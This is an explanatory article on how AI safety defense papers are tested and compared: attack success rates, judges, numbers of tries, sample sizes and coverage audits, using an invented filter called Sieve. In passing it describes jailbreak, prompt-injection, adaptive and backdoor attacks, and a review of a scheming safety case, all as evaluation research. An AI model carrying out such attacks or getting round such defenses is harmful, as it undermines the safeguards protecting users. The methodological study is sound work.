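# Incomplete Testing and Selective Comparison in AI Safety Papers

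## How a safety method is tested, and where gaps arise

In AI safety research, a defense is any method meant to stop people from misusing an AI model, manipulating it or making it leak data. Incomplete testing means trying a proposed defense on only some tasks, attacks and models. Selective comparison means comparing the defense with rival methods using only the part of the evidence that favors it, intentionally or not.

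Most of these defenses protect large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and some defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusal. Other defenses deal with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model processes for somebody else. Others deal with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants during training and a particular trigger sets off. The paper usually claims that attacks succeed less often with the method than without it, and that the model remains about as useful as before. It typically supports these claims with a table of percentages. Each percentage depends on choices the authors made, which are easiest to see by following one invented defense through its tests.

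### From harmful requests to a results table

The invented defense, here called Sieve, is a guardrail, a separate filter that scores each prompt for danger before it reaches the model and blocks the most dangerous ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists six points at which a defense can act: training the model, filtering the prompt, rewriting the prompt, steering the generation, revising the finished answer, and blocking it. Sieve acts at the second point, filtering the prompt.

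The Sieve team first needs harmful requests, and will probably take them from a public list. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviors, from copyright violation to chemical weapons. An older list, AdvBench, contains near-duplicates, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-request subset without them. The Sieve team chooses 100 requests.

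The method is then tested against attacks, which turn plain requests into prompts more likely to work, for instance by wrapping them in fiction or translating them. The authors should also state a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Sieve's threat model, the attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot look inside the system.

The attacks used to test a defense can be static or adaptive. A static attack set is a fixed list of inputs collected before the defense existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes account of how the defense works and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers commonly reuse prompts that worked on earlier models when the prompts were published, which makes a robust defense look deceptively easy to build. One reason researchers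 still do this is that adaptive attacks are expensive to run. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used only 40 vulnerable cases per model for its adaptive attacks because the full set was too expensive. It took the success rate of the most successful attack on each defense and averaged these rates across defenses. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

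A defense can look effective only because the target model already resists the attack. Luo and Han tested AIM, a well-known role-play attack, with 100 requests. It worked for all 100 on Vicuna, an old open model, and for none on GPT-4o, where asking directly worked for 7. A test of Sieve using only AIM on GPT-4o could have produced a perfect score even though the filter had no successful attacks to stop. A results table therefore needs a row for the model with no defense.

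The last part of a test is the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The crudest judges search for stock phrases of refusal and record a success when they find none. Others are classifiers trained on labeled examples, or language models that follow a written rubric. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages at 96.0% with the keyword rule and at 2.7% with a rubric that rewards specific and convincing answers. Of the 50 responses they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

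Rubrics and classifiers make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six common judges against human labels, running five of them on the same language model. On 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human labelers saw a failed attack in about a third of the responses it counted as successes. Counting failed attacks as successes makes a defense look worse than it is, while missing successful attacks makes it look better.

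Once the judge has ruled on every response, the arithmetic is short. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful:

ASR = (1/N) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)

Here N is the number of attempts, and each J is the judge's verdict on one of them, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 4 of Sieve's 100 verdicts are 1, the ASR is 4%. A lower ASR is better for the defense. Two papers' rates are comparable only if they use the same settings, several of which the formula doesn't show. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the model's response could by itself shift the ASR by up to 30% under older, phrase-matching judges. Luo and Han distinguish an ASR that averages over repeated attempts from one that counts a request as a successful attack if any attempt succeeds.

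A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so ASR needs to be reported alongside measures of usefulness on ordinary tasks and of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Tests such as XSTest measure over-refusal using innocent questions that contain alarming words. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 11 defenses. With the Self-Defend defense, the model Gemma-2 accepted none of the unsafe requests but flatly refused more than half of the harmless ones in XSTest.

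*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defense that adjusts a model's internal activity while the model generates text. On one model, the full method stopped 97.00% of attacks and refused 1.43% of harmless prompts. With one component removed, it still stopped 94.00% of attacks but refused 83.40% of harmless prompts. Anyone who saw only the attack results would think the two versions were nearly equal.

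### The evaluation grid

Together, these choices form an evaluation grid, the table of all combinations that a full comparison would fill. Suppose the field has 5 defenses worth comparing (Sieve and four rivals), 6 attacks, 4 models and 3 metrics (ASR, usefulness and over-refusal). The grid then has 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 360 cells. The Sieve paper reports only the ASR for all five defenses against three attacks on two models, which fills 5 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 30 cells. Its coverage, the share of the relevant grid that it reports, is about 8%.

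That figure slightly understates Sieve's coverage. Usefulness and over-refusal tests contain no attacks, so their results are the same in cells that differ only by attack. Counting each such result once leaves 160 distinct measurements, and Sieve's 30 are still less than a fifth of them.

The main table in *TERM* compares nine methods (the undefended model, seven competing methods and TERM) on nine tests and three models, giving 243 results with no blanks. Yet Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, and attacks spread over several messages, to future work. How complete the coverage is depends on which methods, tests and models one considers relevant, and a full table can still omit many of the relevant combinations.

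The same table shows how the choice of attacks can change which method looks better. On Gemma-2, TERM stops 89.29% of attacks on average, and a competing method called Surgical stops 79.00%. But Surgical does better on four of the seven attacks. A paper that tested only those four would have accurately reported averages of 98.25% for Surgical and 87.25% for TERM, reversing the ranking.

### Four faults that look alike

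Criticism of a thin results table tends to run together four different faults, which differ in how much a reader can detect.

| Fault | What it would be in Sieve's case | What the published page shows | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody ran Sieve against the translation attack | The missing cell, to a reader who knows that the attack exists | What the result would have been |
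| Mismatch | Sieve's paper uses two models and a rival's paper uses two others | The difference, once both papers are open side by side | Any setting that either paper omits |
| Selective reporting | The authors ran a fourth attack and left the result out | Nothing beyond an apparent gap | That the run ever happened |
| Weak baseline | The authors tuned Sieve for weeks and ran its rivals on default settings | Which rivals appear, and any settings the authors state | How hard anyone tried to make the rivals work |

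Gaps are the least deceptive of the four, and some authors state them openly, as Dang and colleagues do. Mismatches are harder to find. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded attack results with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and defense results with the resulting loss of usefulness. Where a paper lacked those details, they kept only a narrower claim in words.

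Selective reporting is the gap that outsiders cannot detect from the paper alone, because an omitted result looks the same as a test that nobody ran. It need not involve deceit. Researchers may drop a result because a run crashed or the judge's verdicts looked wrong, and they are more likely to have such doubts when the result is disappointing. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, attribute a range of bad practices short of fraud to the strong incentive to report a record score.

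A baseline is the existing or simple method that a paper compares with its own. Readers can notice when an obvious strong baseline is missing, but it is harder to see how much effort went into tuning the baselines that were included. In the *TERM* table, a rival defense called ROSE raises the share of attacks stopped by almost 42 percentage points on Llama-3.1 and by less than 4 on Qwen2.5. Perhaps ROSE transfers badly between models, or perhaps it needed different settings on Qwen2.5. The scores alone fit either explanation, though it helps that Dang and colleagues document their baseline configurations in an appendix.

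### Why an empty cell costs a safety claim more

All four faults occur in papers about what AI can do as well as in papers about making it safe, but they do more damage in safety papers because of what those papers claim. One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, regardless of the problems nobody tried. A defense paper, however, claims that something will not happen, even under conditions nobody has tried yet. Zhang (2026) makes the same contrast in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, where claims for a defense are described as "implicitly universal", while claims for an attack "need only be existential".

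Herley (2016) pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a computer system is insecure, but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) applies this argument to tests of AI models. Behavioral tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates with the test.

Attackers make this worse because they look for cases where a method fails. People using a translation program don't look for sentences it gets wrong, so a good average over typical sentences is useful to them. But if Sieve fails against one attack out of six, a competent attacker will use that one, however well Sieve does on average against the other five.

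A clean result on a test of ordinary size is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, with arithmetic that statisticians have used for decades. Suppose 520 harmful prompts produce no harmful response. If the true rate of harmful responses were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^520. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass the whole test only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass 59.4% of the time.

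A reader needs both the number of tests and the number of failures to use this arithmetic. In nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both figures stated exactly. The bound also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, and it covers only the kinds of prompt tested. A test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of prompt, unless there is reason to think they behave like the tested ones. This is the main difficulty with Sieve's empty cells. Running the same three attacks ten thousand more times would tighten the bound for those three but leave the other three untested.

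The contrast with capability research has limits. A paper claiming that one model programs better than another also needs broad coverage, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single successful jailbreak does not establish how consistently the attack works. Safety claims also don't have to rest on tests alone. A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody tried, though only within its assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. The reviewers objected that the argument relied almost exclusively on behavioral tests, whereas traditional safety engineering would add evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

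An easier remedy is for the Sieve paper to claim less. Its 30 cells can support the claim that Sieve lowers the success rate of three known attacks on two models, with an unmeasured effect on harmless requests. To claim that Sieve protects language models against jailbreaks, the paper would need results for the rest of the grid and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

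## When two reported results can be compared

Suppose the Sieve paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% and the paper on a rival filter reports 9%. Sieve's lower number describes the results of two sets of tests. The claim that Sieve would also let through fewer attacks on new requests is an inference from those results. Calling Sieve safer adds a value judgment, because it assumes that ASR is the right thing to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when a difference in ASR supports these larger claims.

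### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds across some wider set of cases. This chance, the estimand, has no definite value until the researchers specify three things. The success criteria determine which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The attack conditions cover what the attacker knows and what resources they have, for instance whether they can develop the attack on the target model itself. Chouldechova and colleagues call the combination a probabilistic threat model.

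In the simplest case, with one response per request, the estimand is

true success rate = P(s(R) = 1)

Here R is the model's response to a request drawn at random from the distribution of goals, and s(R) is 1 if the response really meets the success criteria. Researchers generally can't observe s directly or test every possible request, so they use an imperfect judge and a finite list of requests.

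Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities they are meant to estimate, their estimands, are worth comparing for the claim someone wants to make. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain coherence with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. With enough patients, that is good evidence that the new treatment prolongs life. But if the 65% were a two-year survival rate, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part, because more people survive two years than three under almost any treatment. They argue that the equivalent mistake is common in jailbreak papers, though no reasonable medical study would contain it.

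A comparison can be invalid even when both tests are run the same way. If a developer trains a new model on a public benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for that model as it did for the old one. Valid comparisons sometimes require different procedures. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, based on a shared definition of toxic speech.

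### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence concerns the number of tries. If each try against a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try of an attack has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in 10 tries and about 92% in 50. A paper could report any of these three figures as the attack success rate (ASR) for the same attack against the same defense.

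They find this mismatch in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the decoding settings controlling how randomly a model picks its words. The paper reported an attack success rate of 89% on one version of Llama 2, against 31% for GCG, an attack that optimizes a string of characters to add to the request. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, 8 at each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one response per request. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

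To test how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They collected 49 responses to every request at each of the 49 settings, and later added two settings with more randomness. On the larger model, the ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose much more than the single-response ASR as randomness increased.

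More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These effects roughly canceled in the average for a single try. Over 49 tries, however, even a small increase from near zero can make at least one success much more likely. The high ASR therefore came mostly from combining random settings with many tries. On the smaller model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings also had some effect without repeated tries.

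Unequal numbers of tries can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but their baseline asked each plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, with highly random sampling, the ASR on the smaller Llama 2 was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result gives good reason to doubt that most of these jailbreaks beat repeating the plain request. For the same reason, a defense paper needs to give the undefended model as many tries as the defended one.

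Papers sometimes use the same name for different counting rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rule that counts a request as a success if any version of the attack works on it. The paper on GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak, uses "Top-1" for the ASR of the single best version. If three versions each work on a different third of the requests, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 33%.

### Why the number of tries can reverse a ranking

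Readers can't use the formula above to convert a one-try ASR into a 50-try ASR. The formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it generally gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over requests with different chances of success.

Two hypothetical defenses show how inaccurate it can be to estimate the attack success rate (ASR) over k tries from the single-try rate p with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Defense X leaves every request with a 2% chance of success per try. Defense Y always blocks 96% of requests and never blocks the other 4%. With one try, X looks twice as good, with an ASR of 2% against Y's 4%. With 50 tries, X's ASR rises to about 64%, while Y's stays at 4%. The formula would have predicted 87% for Y.

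Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that tries against any one request are independent. For large N, the ASR after N tries is then approximately

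1 − C × N^(−a)

where C and a depend on the shape of the distribution. The more requests have chances close to zero, the smaller a is and the more slowly the ASR grows. From 100 tries per request, their estimate of the ASR at 1,000 tries was off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found a reversal in real data. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM with one try, and better by the time both had 15.

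Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, also depart from the simple formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts with an equal 4.7% chance would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so a reader could not have calculated the 63% from the 4.7% alone. The rate may have grown more slowly because some cases were much harder than others, or because attempts that followed a failure tended to fail for the same reason.

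Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing the search settings. At first, an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% and one that uses nested fiction scored 32%. They then limited both to five responses per request, which gave the fiction attack more tries and the rewriting attack fewer. Rewriting then scored 16% and fiction 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run from five to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the difference.

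Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that attack success rates for single attempts, many attempts and attacks spread over a conversation estimate different things, and that researchers should not merge them into a single robustness curve. They also want researchers to choose the number of attempts before the evaluation and report a sequence of results. Otherwise, researchers can end the curve at the point where their own defense looks best.

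### Errors in the judge and in the requests

Two papers can use the same counting rule and still get incomparable results if the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR it reports will on average be

t × (true success rate) + f × (1 − true success rate)

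Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The judge's average ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because its true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) are 76% and 16% on the first but 90% and 30% on the second. Readers therefore can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy whether two ASRs can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and each attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

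Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook the distinctive way Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, responded safely for compliance. Such mistakes were rare on other models, so a table built from those verdicts would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

More tries per request make a false alarm more likely, because each response gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes and its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 tries per request, the measured ASR would be about 39.5% even if no attack ever worked. A judge that performs well on single responses may therefore be useless for a test with many tries.

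The requests can also be invalid. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break providers' usage policies, and concluded that models were especially vulnerable on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of telling it to, and two were clearly harmless. A high ASR on these ten requests shows mainly that models answer mild questions about politics. Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar weakness, because the requests in one category may be easier to get answered than those in another.

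It is also unclear how well the standard lists represent the requests that a deployed model receives. Kaur used two automatic measures of textual similarity to compare two of these lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the queries came from ordinary users, whose requests should differ from a list of attacks. The benchmarks should instead be compared with the requests attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of these.

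### Averages over different attacks

Two honest papers can rank a pair of defenses in the wrong order, even with perfect judges and the same number of tries. Suppose there are three attacks, and the true ASRs of defenses A and B are as follows.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean in its own paper | Mean over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 10% | 20% | 50% | 15% (attacks 1 and 2) | 26.7% |
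| Defense B | 2% | 12% | 40% | 26% (attacks 2 and 3) | 18% |

Suppose defense B lets through a smaller share of every attack than defense A does. But A's paper tests attacks 1 and 2 and reports that a mean of 15% get through, while B's paper tests attacks 2 and 3 and reports a mean of 26%. Someone who reads only the two abstracts will conclude that A is better by 11 percentage points.

On B's pair of attacks, A would have averaged 35%, so B is 9 points better there. But that pair is 20 points harder for A than the pair in A's own paper, so A appears to be 11 points ahead. More testing of the same attacks wouldn't help, because every number in both papers is already exact.

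A careful reader could compare results only on the attacks that both papers ran. Here that is attack 2, where B does better, by 12% to 20%. This comparison is fair, but it covers one attack, and any conclusion about the other two requires assuming that the same defense would do better there. Often two papers have no attack in common, or they run an attack of the same name with different settings.

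In principle, two papers can use different attacks and still estimate the same quantity if both draw their attacks at random from the same defined set. The choice of attacks would then make their mean ASRs differ only by chance. But if each paper used only two attacks, with ASRs as far apart as 10% and 50%, this chance variation would obscure most real differences between defenses. Researchers also usually choose attacks because they are well known, within budget or relevant to the defense, rather than at random.

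Choosing different requests causes the same problem. *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), cites papers that cut existing lists down to 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Many such papers explain their selection badly or not at all. Using fewer prompts saves computing time for each paper, but anyone who wants a fair comparison must rerun all the competing methods on their own selection, so the field as a whole may use more. *Position* suggests that new datasets come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that authors still run the full set for their main claims.

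### How much of a difference could be luck

The errors discussed so far are systematic, so larger samples do not remove them. Random error is a separate problem. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, which gives an observed ASR of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. That interval accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts. Randomness in the model's responses and shifts in the kinds of prompts attackers use can add more uncertainty.

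Common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts, so even with 500 prompts, the interval around 50% would run from about 46% to 54%. Comparing two defenses is harder than measuring one, since both numbers are uncertain. With 150 separate prompts for each and ASRs near 50%, the defenses have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Running both on the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can reveal smaller differences, but this requires the verdict for each prompt, and most results tables contain only totals.

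Beyer and colleagues also checked a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, who had a large internal set of tests. Some of the paper's key results would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

Defense papers often report ASRs near zero. If none of n independent tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur's bound of 0.57% for 520 prompts is one example. Zero failures in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 50 with nearly 6%. So if Sieve stops 96 of 100 attacks and a rival stops all 100, these results don't yet establish that the rival is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.12 for that difference if each filter faced its own 100 attacks.

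Selection adds to the effect of luck. Suppose Sieve and a rival are equally good, and the authors compare them on six independent benchmarks. Each comparison has a 5% chance of reaching significance by accident, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

About half of these chance results would favor the rival. The chance of at least one significant result in Sieve's favor is about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single test. If the difference doesn't have to be significant, Sieve will do better than the rival on at least one benchmark about 98% of the time. If each benchmark has 150 prompts per defense and ASRs are near 50%, the most favorable of the six differences will average around 7 percentage points by chance alone.

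These figures assume that the benchmarks are independent. Real benchmarks often share prompts and models, so their results are correlated and the 26% falls. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the six would have to be significant at the 0.83% level. But readers can apply this correction only if the paper reports how many comparisons its authors ran, and selective reporting hides that number.

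### What a clean test can establish

Kaur asks how large a test would have to be before a perfect result meant much. The setup compares two hypotheses about a model: either it produces harmful responses at some rate p, or it is safer and produces them at half that rate. (The calculation works for other ratios, but a 50% reduction is the one that Kaur says safety reports claim most often.) After n prompts with no harmful response, the evidence is the ratio

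Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

which compares how likely the clean result is under each hypothesis. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the result barely favors the safer hypothesis. With p = 1%, it is about 0.07, which shifts the odds toward the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14.

Kaur builds two theorems on this. Choose the factor F by which a clean result should shift the odds, and the largest number of tests N that anyone could afford. The boundary is then at a harm rate of about

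p_min ≈ 2 ln(F) / N

Some number of tests within the limit is enough above this rate, provided that none of them produces a harmful response (first theorem), but no number within the limit is enough below it (second theorem). With a limit of 100,000 tests and a modest goal of doubling the odds, this rate is about one harmful response in 72,000.

The choice of F depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

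The theorems assume a fixed scoring rule and approximately independent tests. A judge that also flags borderline responses reports a higher rate, which may make a type of harm detectable again. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a list is only as informative as a list of independent prompts about 29% as long. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150 independent ones.

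When an expert attacks a model adaptively, sending a hundred prompts that each build on earlier replies, the whole campaign counts as one trial, and a second trial requires a new campaign. A single campaign can still be very informative. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it would break 90% of both, the attack is powerful, but its failure doesn't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations, and estimating the real ones would require running the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or safe.

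Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight published test suites, using only their sizes and assumed harm rates. The table shows four of them. Power is the chance that comparing two models would detect that one has half the harm rate of the other.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% | Chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% |
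| HarmBench (text requests) | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% |

Most of the suites are large enough to test a single model for fairly common harms. If the true harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995, and none of the suites has that many. Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, far more than the largest suite contains. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a defense keeps the harm rate below 1%, but much too small to show that it works better than a defense with twice its harm rate.

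Kaur admits that this audit has its own problem with estimands. XSTest's 250 prompts test for over-refusal, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result would mean something different on each. The audit's results are best read as being about sample size, and they hold for any list of prompts with the same number of independent tests.

Theory can't establish how often published papers break these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues took their examples from well-cited jailbreak studies, and they report that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. But they picked those cases to illustrate an argument, and they don't estimate what share of the literature has the same faults. Estimating that share requires a systematic count of what a large set of papers tested and reported.

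## What counts of safety papers show

Several teams have read a set of safety papers and recorded which datasets, attacks, models and metrics each paper used. These counts can show how common a practice is, but not that a paper's conclusion is wrong, because that depends on what the missing test would have found. They also can't distinguish withheld results from tests that nobody ran.

How far a count generalizes depends on how the team chose the papers and whether anyone checked the coding. The sets described here range from 10 to 183 papers, and only one team reports that two people coded every paper.

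### Ten early papers on automated attacks

The earliest of these counts, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the HarmBench benchmark in early 2024. Their paper included a table of ten earlier papers on automated red teaming, which uses software to find prompts that make a model misbehave. Together, the ten papers covered 18 attack methods and used at least nine evaluation setups.

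Only two of the nine setups appear in more than one paper. Some papers used the AdvBench list of 520 requests, and others used lists of 40, 42, 50, 100 or 390. The judge could be a keyword rule, a human reader, a trained classifier or a language model. Mazeika and colleagues compared four of these judges with human labels, and agreement ranged from 64% for a judge based on ChatGLM to 88% for one based on GPT-4.

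The table is easier to assess as a network in which two methods are linked if at least one paper tested both. Eighteen methods make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. The ten papers link only 27 of these pairs (about 18%), and 25 of those links depend on a single paper.

The links divide the methods into five unconnected groups. The largest group has eleven methods: GCG, PEZ, GBDA, AutoPrompt, PAIR, TAP, PAP, ARCA, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the MasterKey prompts. Another has four methods, all from a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. The other three groups have one method each: Persona and two collections of jailbreak templates. None of the papers on these three methods compared its method with any of the other 17.

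Two methods that no paper tested together can sometimes be compared indirectly, through a third method that was in both papers. Suppose one paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% for attack A and 40% for GCG, while another reports 50% for attack B and 20% for GCG. A has the higher ASR, but B has the larger lead over GCG. The indirect estimate of A's advantage over B is

(60 − 40) − (50 − 20) = −10 percentage points

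so B comes out ahead. Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic to compare two drugs when separate trials tested each one only against a placebo.

Subtracting GCG's result corrects for differences in setup only if they change every attack's success rate by the same amount. A stricter judge might lower A's success rate more than GCG's, and if GCG already succeeds 90% of the time, no attack can beat it by 30 points. Indirect estimates are also noisier than direct ones. If the difference within each paper has a standard error of 5 points, the indirect estimate has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.

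In the largest group, the papers directly compare 21 of the 55 pairs of methods. Readers can estimate the other 34 indirectly, because papers have compared GCG with each of the other ten methods. Without the GCG comparisons, AutoDAN would not be compared with any other method in the group, and GPTFuzzer and MasterKey would be compared only with each other.

Indirect comparison fails between groups because they share no method whose results could be subtracted. This affects 92 of the 153 pairs (60%), for which the ten papers report only raw attack success rates from different setups.

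Mazeika and colleagues used the table to argue for their own benchmark, and they don't say how they found the ten papers. Their caption overstates the problem by calling the comparisons "non-overlapping", since six of the ten papers tested GCG. Some of the missing comparisons matter little. Perez and colleagues mainly looked for prompts that produced offensive text, which is a different goal from getting answers to specific harmful requests. Counting only the 11 connected methods raises coverage from 18% to 38%, so the figure depends a good deal on which methods count as rivals.

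### What 183 papers on backdoor defenses tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) made the largest count, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security). They collected 181 papers on backdoor defenses from four leading security conferences and five leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added two older papers from elsewhere, on STRIP and Fine Pruning, because these defenses were the second and third most popular baselines. They read all 183 papers by hand and published the details of each in a spreadsheet.

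Most of these papers study image classifiers. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains the trigger, and ASR here is the share of images with the trigger for which this happens. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly, and researchers use it to check whether the defense has damaged the model.

| What the paper tested or provided | Share of papers |
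|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| An adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Attack success rate | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Running time of the defense | About 5% |
| How hard the attack is to notice | 9 of 183 papers |
| Source code | About 80% |

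MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small color pictures in ten classes. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it is much closer to what a deployed classifier has to handle.

Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that 73% of defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they say that 73% were tested *only* on those two datasets. The first claim is more likely to be right, because they also found that most defenses were tested on three datasets. That would be impossible if nearly three quarters of the papers used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

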